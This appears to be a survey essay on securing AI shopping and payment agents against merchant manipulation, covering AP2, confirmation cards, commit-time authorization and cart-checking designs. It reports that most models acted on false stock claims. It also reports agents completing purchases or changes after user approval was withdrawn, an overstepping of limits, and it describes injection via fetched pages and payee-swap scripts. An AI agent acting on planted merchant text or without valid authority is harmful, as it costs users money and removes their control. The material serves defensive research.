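The prompts stop when the user states a budget because the rule counts the budget as permission to spend up to that amount. The paper says that this removes the unnecessary prompts "while leaving the coverage intact". That seems inconsistent with the rule. If the user has set a $500 limit, the rule doesn't trigger a prompt for the $480 laptop, and the false stock claim costs the user $60 without any warning. The rule as described can therefore protect only people who haven't set a limit, or whose agent has already gone over it. The paper also says the rule should catch promoted products that fit within a generous budget, which contradicts the same description.

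A better rule would separate the spending limit from permission to buy. Someone who sets a $500 limit usually means that the agent shouldn't spend more than $500, not that any lower price is fine. The software could offer a second setting, such as "tell me if a matching product costs at least $20 less". Users would see more prompts, but they could control the number by changing the $20 threshold.

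The rule also needs a trustworthy way to find the cheapest match. If it ignores stock levels, it will interrupt honest purchases whenever the cheapest laptop is sold out. If it relies on the merchant's catalog for stock levels, a dishonest merchant can mark the $420 laptop as unavailable, making the $480 one the cheapest remaining match. Letting the model decide which products match also lets the merchant influence the result, since the model has just read the merchant's false claim. Prices from other shops would help, but they take longer to collect.

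A merchant can also stay below the rule's threshold by promoting a product that costs the same as the cheapest match, or by bundling an accessory with the laptop under a single product number. A user who approves every prompt without reading it gets no protection.

If the user is away, AP2's `unresolved_constraint` error could bring them back to confirm. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, either the merchant or the credential provider can return this error. But here the merchant profits from the more expensive laptop and the credential provider can't see what is in the cart, so the agent's own software would have to start the confirmation.

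### Some models resist, but most don't

How often the false stock claim works depends heavily on the model. These are some of the rates at which models recommended the more expensive product:

| Model | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% | 63.4% to 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.1% | 56.1% to 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 51.2% to 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48.1% | 37.4% to 58.9% |
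| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% | 31.5% to 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% | 15.8% to 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% | 0.2% to 6.5% |

The 17 Google models tested all fell between 23.3% and 73.3%, and the larger ones weren't safer. A reply-length limit cut off Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers before they named a product, which at first made it appear to resist every time. Claude Opus 5 often checked the claim with the merchant, suggested another product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand.

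Models that resist instructions in merchant text can still accept a false claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios but acted on a false claim in 9 of 32. The comparison is rough because the scenarios were different, but a higher rate for false claims makes sense. Developers train models to ignore instructions from web pages, but a shopping agent can't ignore every statement about stock and still shop well.

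The researchers also tried the attack on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When they put the same claim on a web page for the assistant to fetch, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never recommended that product in 12 other trials where the page lacked the claim. The assistant's filter evidently covered what users typed but not what the assistant read online, which is where a merchant's text would be.

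Developers who can choose their model should test the exact version they plan to use. This testing doesn't solve the problem for a protocol like AP2, which many companies use with models they choose themselves. Even a rate of 1.2% would mean about 12 bad recommendations per 1,000 shoppers who encountered such a claim.

### Zero false positives, measured on 68 carts

The paper says that its structural checks block corrupted carts "with zero false positives", meaning they never reject an honest purchase. The benchmark's 1,050 harmless scenarios seem suitable for testing this. But for the cart checks, the paper's summary of results gives only a count of 0 out of 68 carts and an arithmetic argument. Those 68 carts come from the attacks that used false stock claims, and they match the listing by definition, so display binding couldn't have rejected them.

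Even a random sample of 68 honest carts would be too small. With no rejections among 68, the true rejection rate could still be as high as about 5%, or one honest purchase in 20. No rejections among all 1,050 harmless scenarios would have lowered that upper limit to about 0.4%.

The appeal to arithmetic is partly convincing. A correct program won't reject a cart that matches the listing, but it's less clear how often honest carts match. Many shops calculate shipping and tax only after the buyer enters an address. If neither the listing nor the user's request mentioned shipping, display binding would reject a cart with an honest $24 delivery charge. It would also reject the cart if the shop cut the laptop's price to $450 during checkout, unless the shop kept the $480 line and added a $30 discount. It could also reject carts with a bottle deposit, a free gift or a price rounded after currency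 conversion.

Some of those rejections would be useful, because the user may want to know about a $24 charge, but for the shop they are still lost or delayed sales. The 1,050 harmless scenarios might not have settled the question either, since each consists of a product label, a price, the merchant's identity, a review snippet and some policy text. A proper test would use completed checkouts from real shops, with their taxes, coupons and delivery charges, and count how many fail. It would also need listings that software can read reliably. *Get In, Decide, Prove* examines what evidence of an offer's terms merchants' websites provide today.

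### Who records the listing?

Display binding also depends on an accurate record of the listing. The paper relies on "the honest shopping agent" to make that record and assumes that the user, the agent and the credential provider are all honest. AP2 assumes the opposite about agents.

An honest agent can still record the wrong thing, because all the attacks in this study work by misleading its model. Suppose the model writes the record, and the merchant's text leads it to conclude that the warranty trial comes with every laptop. The model then records both items as displayed. The merchant's cart contains the same two items, so display binding accepts it. The checker has again relied on the model's report, this time about the listing instead of the price.

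The record should therefore come from ordinary code that receives the merchant's reply before the model does and keeps a copy the model can't change. This fits AP2's rule that validation runs in deterministic code. If a payment company runs the check, it also needs a reason to trust the record it receives. *Beyond the Mandate* says verifiers shouldn't rely solely on another party's assertion. If the merchant signed the listing, the payment company could verify the displayed prices itself.

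Recording everything the merchant sends creates another problem, because the record then includes products the user never saw. A shop might return 200 products, including the warranty trial, while the user sees only three laptops. If all 200 count as displayed, the warranty passes the check. If the model picks which ones count, the model controls the record again. When the user is present, ordinary code can solve this by drawing the product list on the screen and recording only the products it drew. A strict quantity check adds protection by setting a limit of zero for anything the user didn't request.

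When the user is away, nobody sees a listing, so the record can show only what the merchant offered to the agent. The checker then needs a list of acceptable products that the user approved beforehand. That list could keep out the warranty trial, but if both laptops were on it, the false stock claim would still work.

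## July to November 2026: checking again at the moment of payment

A cart can match the listing when the checker reads it and still change before payment. AP2 relies on the merchant to catch this by comparing the hash in the mandate with its latest cart. But many shops sign nothing, and a browser agent just clicks the buttons on their sites. Several papers from 2026 add a final comparison in the software that sends or carries out the request.

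### A confirmation card built from the pending request

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built such a check into a web browser that an AI agent operates. When the agent is about to do something irreversible, such as submitting a payment form, the browser takes these steps:

1. Ordinary code finds the button the agent wants to click and reads the form behind it, including hidden fields.
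2. It notes where the form will send its data, who will receive the money and how much.
3. It compares these details with the user's typed instruction. If the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or only asked for information, it marks the action as high-risk.
4. The browser shows the details on a card outside the web page, where the page can't alter them. The most prominent button is "Deny".
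5. If the user approves, the browser records the recipient and the amount.
6. As the request leaves, the code reads both values again. If either has changed, it cancels the request and shows a new card.

One test page has a button labeled "Save draft" that transfers 5,000 to a stranger. A confirmation based on the label would ask the user to approve saving a draft, while the card shows the transfer. On another page, the form contains the right payee until the user approves, and then a script swaps in the attacker's account. Step 6 is meant to catch that swap.

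The researchers used 24 test pages, 13 with attacks and 11 with honest tasks, and counted 293 trials with five models:

| Confirmation | Successful attacks | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Based on the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| Card | 0% | 78% |
| Card, without marking page text as untrusted for the model | 0% | 77% |

No version of the experiment removed only step 6, so only the page that swaps the payee shows what that step does. On that page, the card would have shown the right payee and the user would have approved, so without the second reading the attacker would presumably have received the money. Irshad and colleagues leave systematic tests with changing pages to future work. The "user" was a program that rejected every high-risk action, so the 0% shows that the card displayed the right warning but doesn't show whether people would heed it.

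The published pseudocode can record the wrong amount, which matters for spending limits. It treats any field with a name like "amount", "price", "total" or "qty" as the amount and keeps the last one it finds. If a form lists a total of 540 and then a quantity of 1, the card shows an amount of 1. Step 6 compares only the digits of an amount. If that means dropping the punctuation, $480.00 and $48,000 count as equal.

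A bigger limitation is that the form may not determine what is paid. In a bank transfer, the amount in the form is the amount that moves, but a shop's last button may send only a cart number such as `checkout_abc123`. The card then has no amount to show or compare, so the software has to fetch the cart.

### The cart is unchanged but the approval is gone

Suppose the user approves the $480 laptop and then cancels because a colleague has a spare one. The cart's hash still matches, so a check of the cart alone lets the purchase through. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes *commit-time authorization* to prevent this. At the moment an action takes effect, the software must find at least one approval that is still valid, covers exactly this action, and has all its conditions still met.

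The same approval has to pass every test. Suppose the user approves a cart for $480, then approves a new version for $495 that includes a mouse, and then withdraws the second approval. The merchant's cart still contains the mouse. A checker could test separately whether any approval is live (the first is) and whether any approval matches the current cart (the second does). Both tests would pass, even though the user has no live approval for the $495 cart.

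Real products have had related flaws. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three AI agent products. In 12 of them, the agent did something its approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen left out. In the other five, an approval still applied after a later change, for example to the script it covered. Thirteen of the 17 concern a single product, so the advisories don't show how common these flaws are.

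An experiment tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks, and the instructions allowed a change only while its approval and conditions still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Without a protective check, the models completed this many tasks without valid authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
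|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some of the requests.)

Telling the model about the change helps a lot. A status tool helps only if the model uses it, which GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always did. Neither helps if the user cancels after the model's last check, so the service that carries out the action must also check.

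Even then, the user can cancel between the check and the action. Santos-Grueiro tested this in 300 runs in which one service kept the approvals and another kept the records that the agent changed:

| Check | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the record's version | Missed | Missed |
| Read the record and the approval again, then write | Stopped | Missed |
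| Get a one-time reservation and use it up as part of the write | Stopped | Stopped |

A reservation is a short-lived permission for one exact change. The approval service issues it, and the other service marks it as used in the same database operation that makes the change. In these runs, the withdrawal of approval always came before the approval service issued the reservation. Once issued, a reservation stays valid until it expires, so if it lasts ten seconds and the user cancels after three, the purchase can still go through.

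Short reservations reduce this risk but can expire before a legitimate purchase finishes. In one test between two cloud machines, about 97% of purchases that didn't compete for the same record finished within 100 milliseconds, and all finished within 300. A real shop would probably need longer. The extra checking added less than a millisecond on average.

### Authority for every field

A current approval can still contain a value that an attacker chose. In the camera attack on AP2, a merchant's tool supplied the spending limit. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) would block this by requiring authority for each protected field of an action.

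For the laptop, a product page could supply the product number, once ordinary code had checked it against a list, but not the payee, the spending limit or a field that records the user's approval. The system, CXI, also checks whether the action may happen at all, so that text on a page can't trigger a second purchase. If a field contains something that another program will run or interpret, such as a change to source code, CXI checks what that content would do. It ties all these permissions to a hash of one exact action, so an agent can't combine a permission from one purchase with the details of another.

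Checking the format of a request doesn't achieve this, because an attacker's account number can have the right format too. In 192 fixed test cases, a format check let through every unauthorized action and CXI let through none. Both accepted all the harmless actions.

The researcher also tested CXI with live models on 400 coding tasks. No unauthorized field, effect or action got through, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. In the other 169, the software couldn't parse the output (73 tasks), the agent lacked authority for the effect (61), or the agent acted with authority but failed the task (35). The researcher also ran 720 episodes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to prompt injection, and again observed no unauthorized action among those CXI admitted. However, the agents safely completed only 199 of these episodes across six test conditions.

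These zeros depend on someone classifying every field correctly. An audit of the test policies, which covered 24 tools and 149 fields, initially found 18 problems. Some policies accepted approvals written in ordinary language, and others failed to flag fields whose contents could do harm. CXI can't detect such mistakes, and it protects only actions that pass through its gate.

### Did anything else change?

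An approved request can also have side effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has permission to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The database makes that change, but an automatic rule inside it also adds a notification that nobody approved. The agent sees only that its request succeeded.

The researchers' system, EffectMatch, compares a list of approved changes with a list of actual ones. For a laptop with an unwanted warranty trial, the lists might be

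$$A = \{\text{order 1 laptop},\ \text{charge \$480}\}$$

$$E = \{\text{order 1 laptop},\ \text{charge \$480},\ \text{start warranty trial}\}$$

where A is what the user approved and E is what happened. If the record of changes is complete and the lists match, EffectMatch classifies the result as exact. If the record is complete but the lists differ, the result is diverged, as it is here. If the record may be incomplete, the result is indeterminate. Only an exact result lets later steps continue.

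What EffectMatch can do about a mismatch depends on the other system:

| What the other system allows | When EffectMatch finds an extra change |
|---|---|
| Holding changes for inspection before they become final | Before they take effect, so it can cancel them |
| Accepting only requests that EffectMatch builds, and recognizing repeats | Afterwards |
| Neither | Afterwards, with no way to undo them |

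A buyer can't hold a shop's internal database open to inspect it, so EffectMatch could find the trial only after the purchase, and only if the receipt or the shop's records mention it. It could then stop the agent from reporting the order as correct, but the user would still have to cancel the trial.

In the tests on 12 business tasks, the researchers wrote the approved changes in advance and then inserted faults. EffectMatch rejected all 117 incorrect results and kept all 36 clean ones. Repeating a call changed the outcome in 9 of 36 runs, and EffectMatch rejected only those nine. On three database tasks, a rival checker that examined only the submitted command accepted all 27 faulty results, because the faults weren't in the command.

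In a larger test on 206 tasks, again no incorrect result got through and all 618 clean ones were kept. But the list of approved changes came from earlier clean runs, which a buyer doesn't have before a first purchase. Zhang and colleagues point out that the agent can't write this list from its own request, because then it would be approving itself. In a purchase, the checker could build the list from the signed cart and the user's limits.

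### Tracing a number or reading the cart

Some defenses instead ask where the agent got each value. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, present AuthorityFlow, which works in three steps:

1. From the user's request, it decides which sources may determine which facts. The bank's saved contacts may determine Bob's account number, for example, but a note on an old transaction may not.
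2. When the agent is about to use a tool, AuthorityFlow traces each important value back to the text that supports it.
3. It blocks the call if the text doesn't support the value or the source has no authority over it.

On 144 pairs of tasks, each with a clean and an attacked version, an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B got these results:

| Defense | Successful attacks | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
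| None | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% |
| CaMeL, a stricter system that controls where data may flow | 0.7% | 43.8% |

When the researchers removed the check on each source's authority, the attack success rate rose to 62.5%. AuthorityFlow relies on a language model for its judgments, and 24.3% of attacks succeeded when that model was Llama-3.3-70B. A spending check that fails this often and depends this much on the choice of model can't replace ordinary code that compares two numbers.

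*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, which first plans the task without seeing any outside text. The plan specifies which tools may supply each value, so a flight number has to come from the flight search. If it comes from a hotel listing instead, the software blocks the booking. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced successful attacks from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of its tasks. The design explicitly does not cover attacks in which the permitted source itself is false.

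That exclusion matters for shopping because the merchant writes the product page. The laptop's $480 figure comes from a plausible source, so a check of its origin could pass. A checker that reads the $540 cart works regardless of where the agent got its number.

Tracing is more useful for values that software can't check against the cart. A fraudster's invoice can have a valid signature and a correct total, so software can't tell from the invoice whether the user meant to pay that company. A stored list of approved payees is the best check. If the payee is new, software can at least require the account number to come from the user or a trusted directory instead of an email.

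On websites that sign nothing, the checker can open the checkout page over its own encrypted connection and read the total. This shows that the page came from the shop's address, but it leaves no signature the buyer could use in a dispute. Ordinary code also needs to know where each shop puts the total. At an unfamiliar shop, a language model may have to find it, and then only tracing, of the two methods, is available. The software can require the number to come from the order summary rather than a product description or a review. A payment token capped at that number protects the user's account if the model picks the wrong one.

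### A complete check in eight steps

A checker for merchants that sign their carts can combine these ideas:

1. Fetch the final checkout directly from the merchant. The model supplies only the cart number.
2. Verify the merchant's signature with a key from a trusted list. A key that arrives with the cart proves nothing, because anyone can create one.
3. Parse the cart strictly. Reject duplicate names, missing fields, and currencies or charges that the code doesn't recognize.
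4. Recalculate the total from the items, shipping, tax and discounts, and reject the cart if its stated total differs.
5. Compare the total, payee, items, quantities and any recurring charges with limits that came directly from the user. Include money already spent or reserved.
6. Record an approval that contains the cart's hash, the payee, the exact total, an expiry time and a one-time number.
7. Just before payment, fetch the cart again and compare its hash with the approval. In a single database operation, check that the approval is still valid and unused, mark it as used and reserve the money. Then sign the confirmation with the cart's hash and release a payment token for the exact total.
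8. Compare the receipt and the actual charge with the approved cart, and stop any later steps if they don't match.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its checker still admitted a payment request after a reviewer removed a required field. Comparing the checker with a reference program didn't reveal the flaw because both programs had it.

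In the laptop example, the agent reports $480, but the checker ignores that number and fetches the cart. The signature is valid, and the laptop, the $36 warranty and $24 for shipping add up to the stated $540. Step 5 rejects the cart because the limit is $500. The agent then removes the warranty and chooses store pickup. The new cart totals $480 and passes, so the checker records this approval, with the hash shortened:

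```
cart_sha256    7be04c...
payee          Laptop Shop
total_cents    48000
currency       USD
expires        2026-11-12T15:05:00Z
approval_id    93d1-60f7
```

Several things could still go wrong:

| Problem | What stops it |
|---|---|
| The merchant adds the warranty again after approval | Step 7, because the cart's hash has changed |
| The user cancels before payment | Step 7, because the approval is no longer valid |
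| The agent submits the same approval twice | Step 7, because the one-time number is already used |
| The merchant tries to charge $516 | The token, which allows only $480 |
| The receipt includes a warranty trial | Nothing before payment, but step 8 detects it |

The merchant can still change the cart between the second fetch and the charge, so step 7 uses an exact token as well as a signed hash.

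### Price changes, retries and split deliveries

If the laptop's price drops to $450 before payment, the hash changes and step 7 rejects the cart. The checker can start again at step 1 and approve the cheaper cart without involving the user. But if the price goes up to $499, the same routine approves that too. A merchant could exploit this by raising the price a little each time the agent tries to pay. The checker should store the first total it approved and ask the user before accepting a higher one.

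A hash can also change for a harmless reason, such as a new delivery estimate. In a commit-time authorization test on ticket records, Santos-Grueiro tied each approval to the version of the whole record. This led to 16 refusals across the five models after changes to a field that nobody had read. Merchants can avoid similar refusals by keeping stock counts out of the signed cart, along with delivery estimates unless the buyer needs a guaranteed delivery date.

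Retries are harder because, if the reply to the $480 payment gets lost, the checker can't determine whether the user has paid. It should keep the $480 reserved, issue no new approval, and look up the original payment by its number with the payment provider. If the provider recognizes repeated requests, the software can safely resend the same request with the same number. EffectMatch classifies a payment whose outcome is unknown as indeterminate. A used approval stays used, so the agent can't automatically send a second payment.

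Split deliveries need a different kind of approval. Suppose the café chain's supplier delivers 120 of the 200 chairs in November and the other 80 in December. The first bill is 120 times $47.50 plus $380 for delivery, or $6,080. A single-use approval for the full $9,880 would either reject the second bill or force the chain to pay for everything up front. The checker can instead record the order once and give each bill its own number:

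$$\$9{,}880 - \$6{,}080 = \$3{,}800$$

This is exactly the price of the remaining 80 chairs. If the supplier adds the delivery charge again in December, the bill comes to $4,180 and the checker rejects it. The checker should also verify how many chairs were delivered, because otherwise the supplier could bill for 80 and deliver 60. That count has to come from the warehouse rather than the supplier's invoice.

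### Payments that bypass the checker

These checks don't help if the agent can pay some other way. A shop account may have a saved card or a gift card balance, and a browser may autofill card details. An agent that can run its own programs might call a payment service directly. Commit-time authorization and CXI both assume that every protected action passes through their check.

EffectMatch tests this assumption where it can. Before it runs a protected database operation, it lists the ways the operation could make a lasting change, and starts only if each one is monitored or blocked. A shopping agent's developer can do something similar by keeping all card details in the checker, removing saved cards from the accounts the agent uses, and blocking the agent's access to other payment services. The agent then cannot pay without a token from the checker.

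An agent may still be able to commit the user to a deal, for example if the café chain's agent accepts the supplier's higher price by email. The chain can route the agent's outgoing offers and acceptances through the checker, but a binding promise could be hidden in an ordinary sentence. It's safer for the chain to agree with its suppliers beforehand that only a signed deal object counts as an order.
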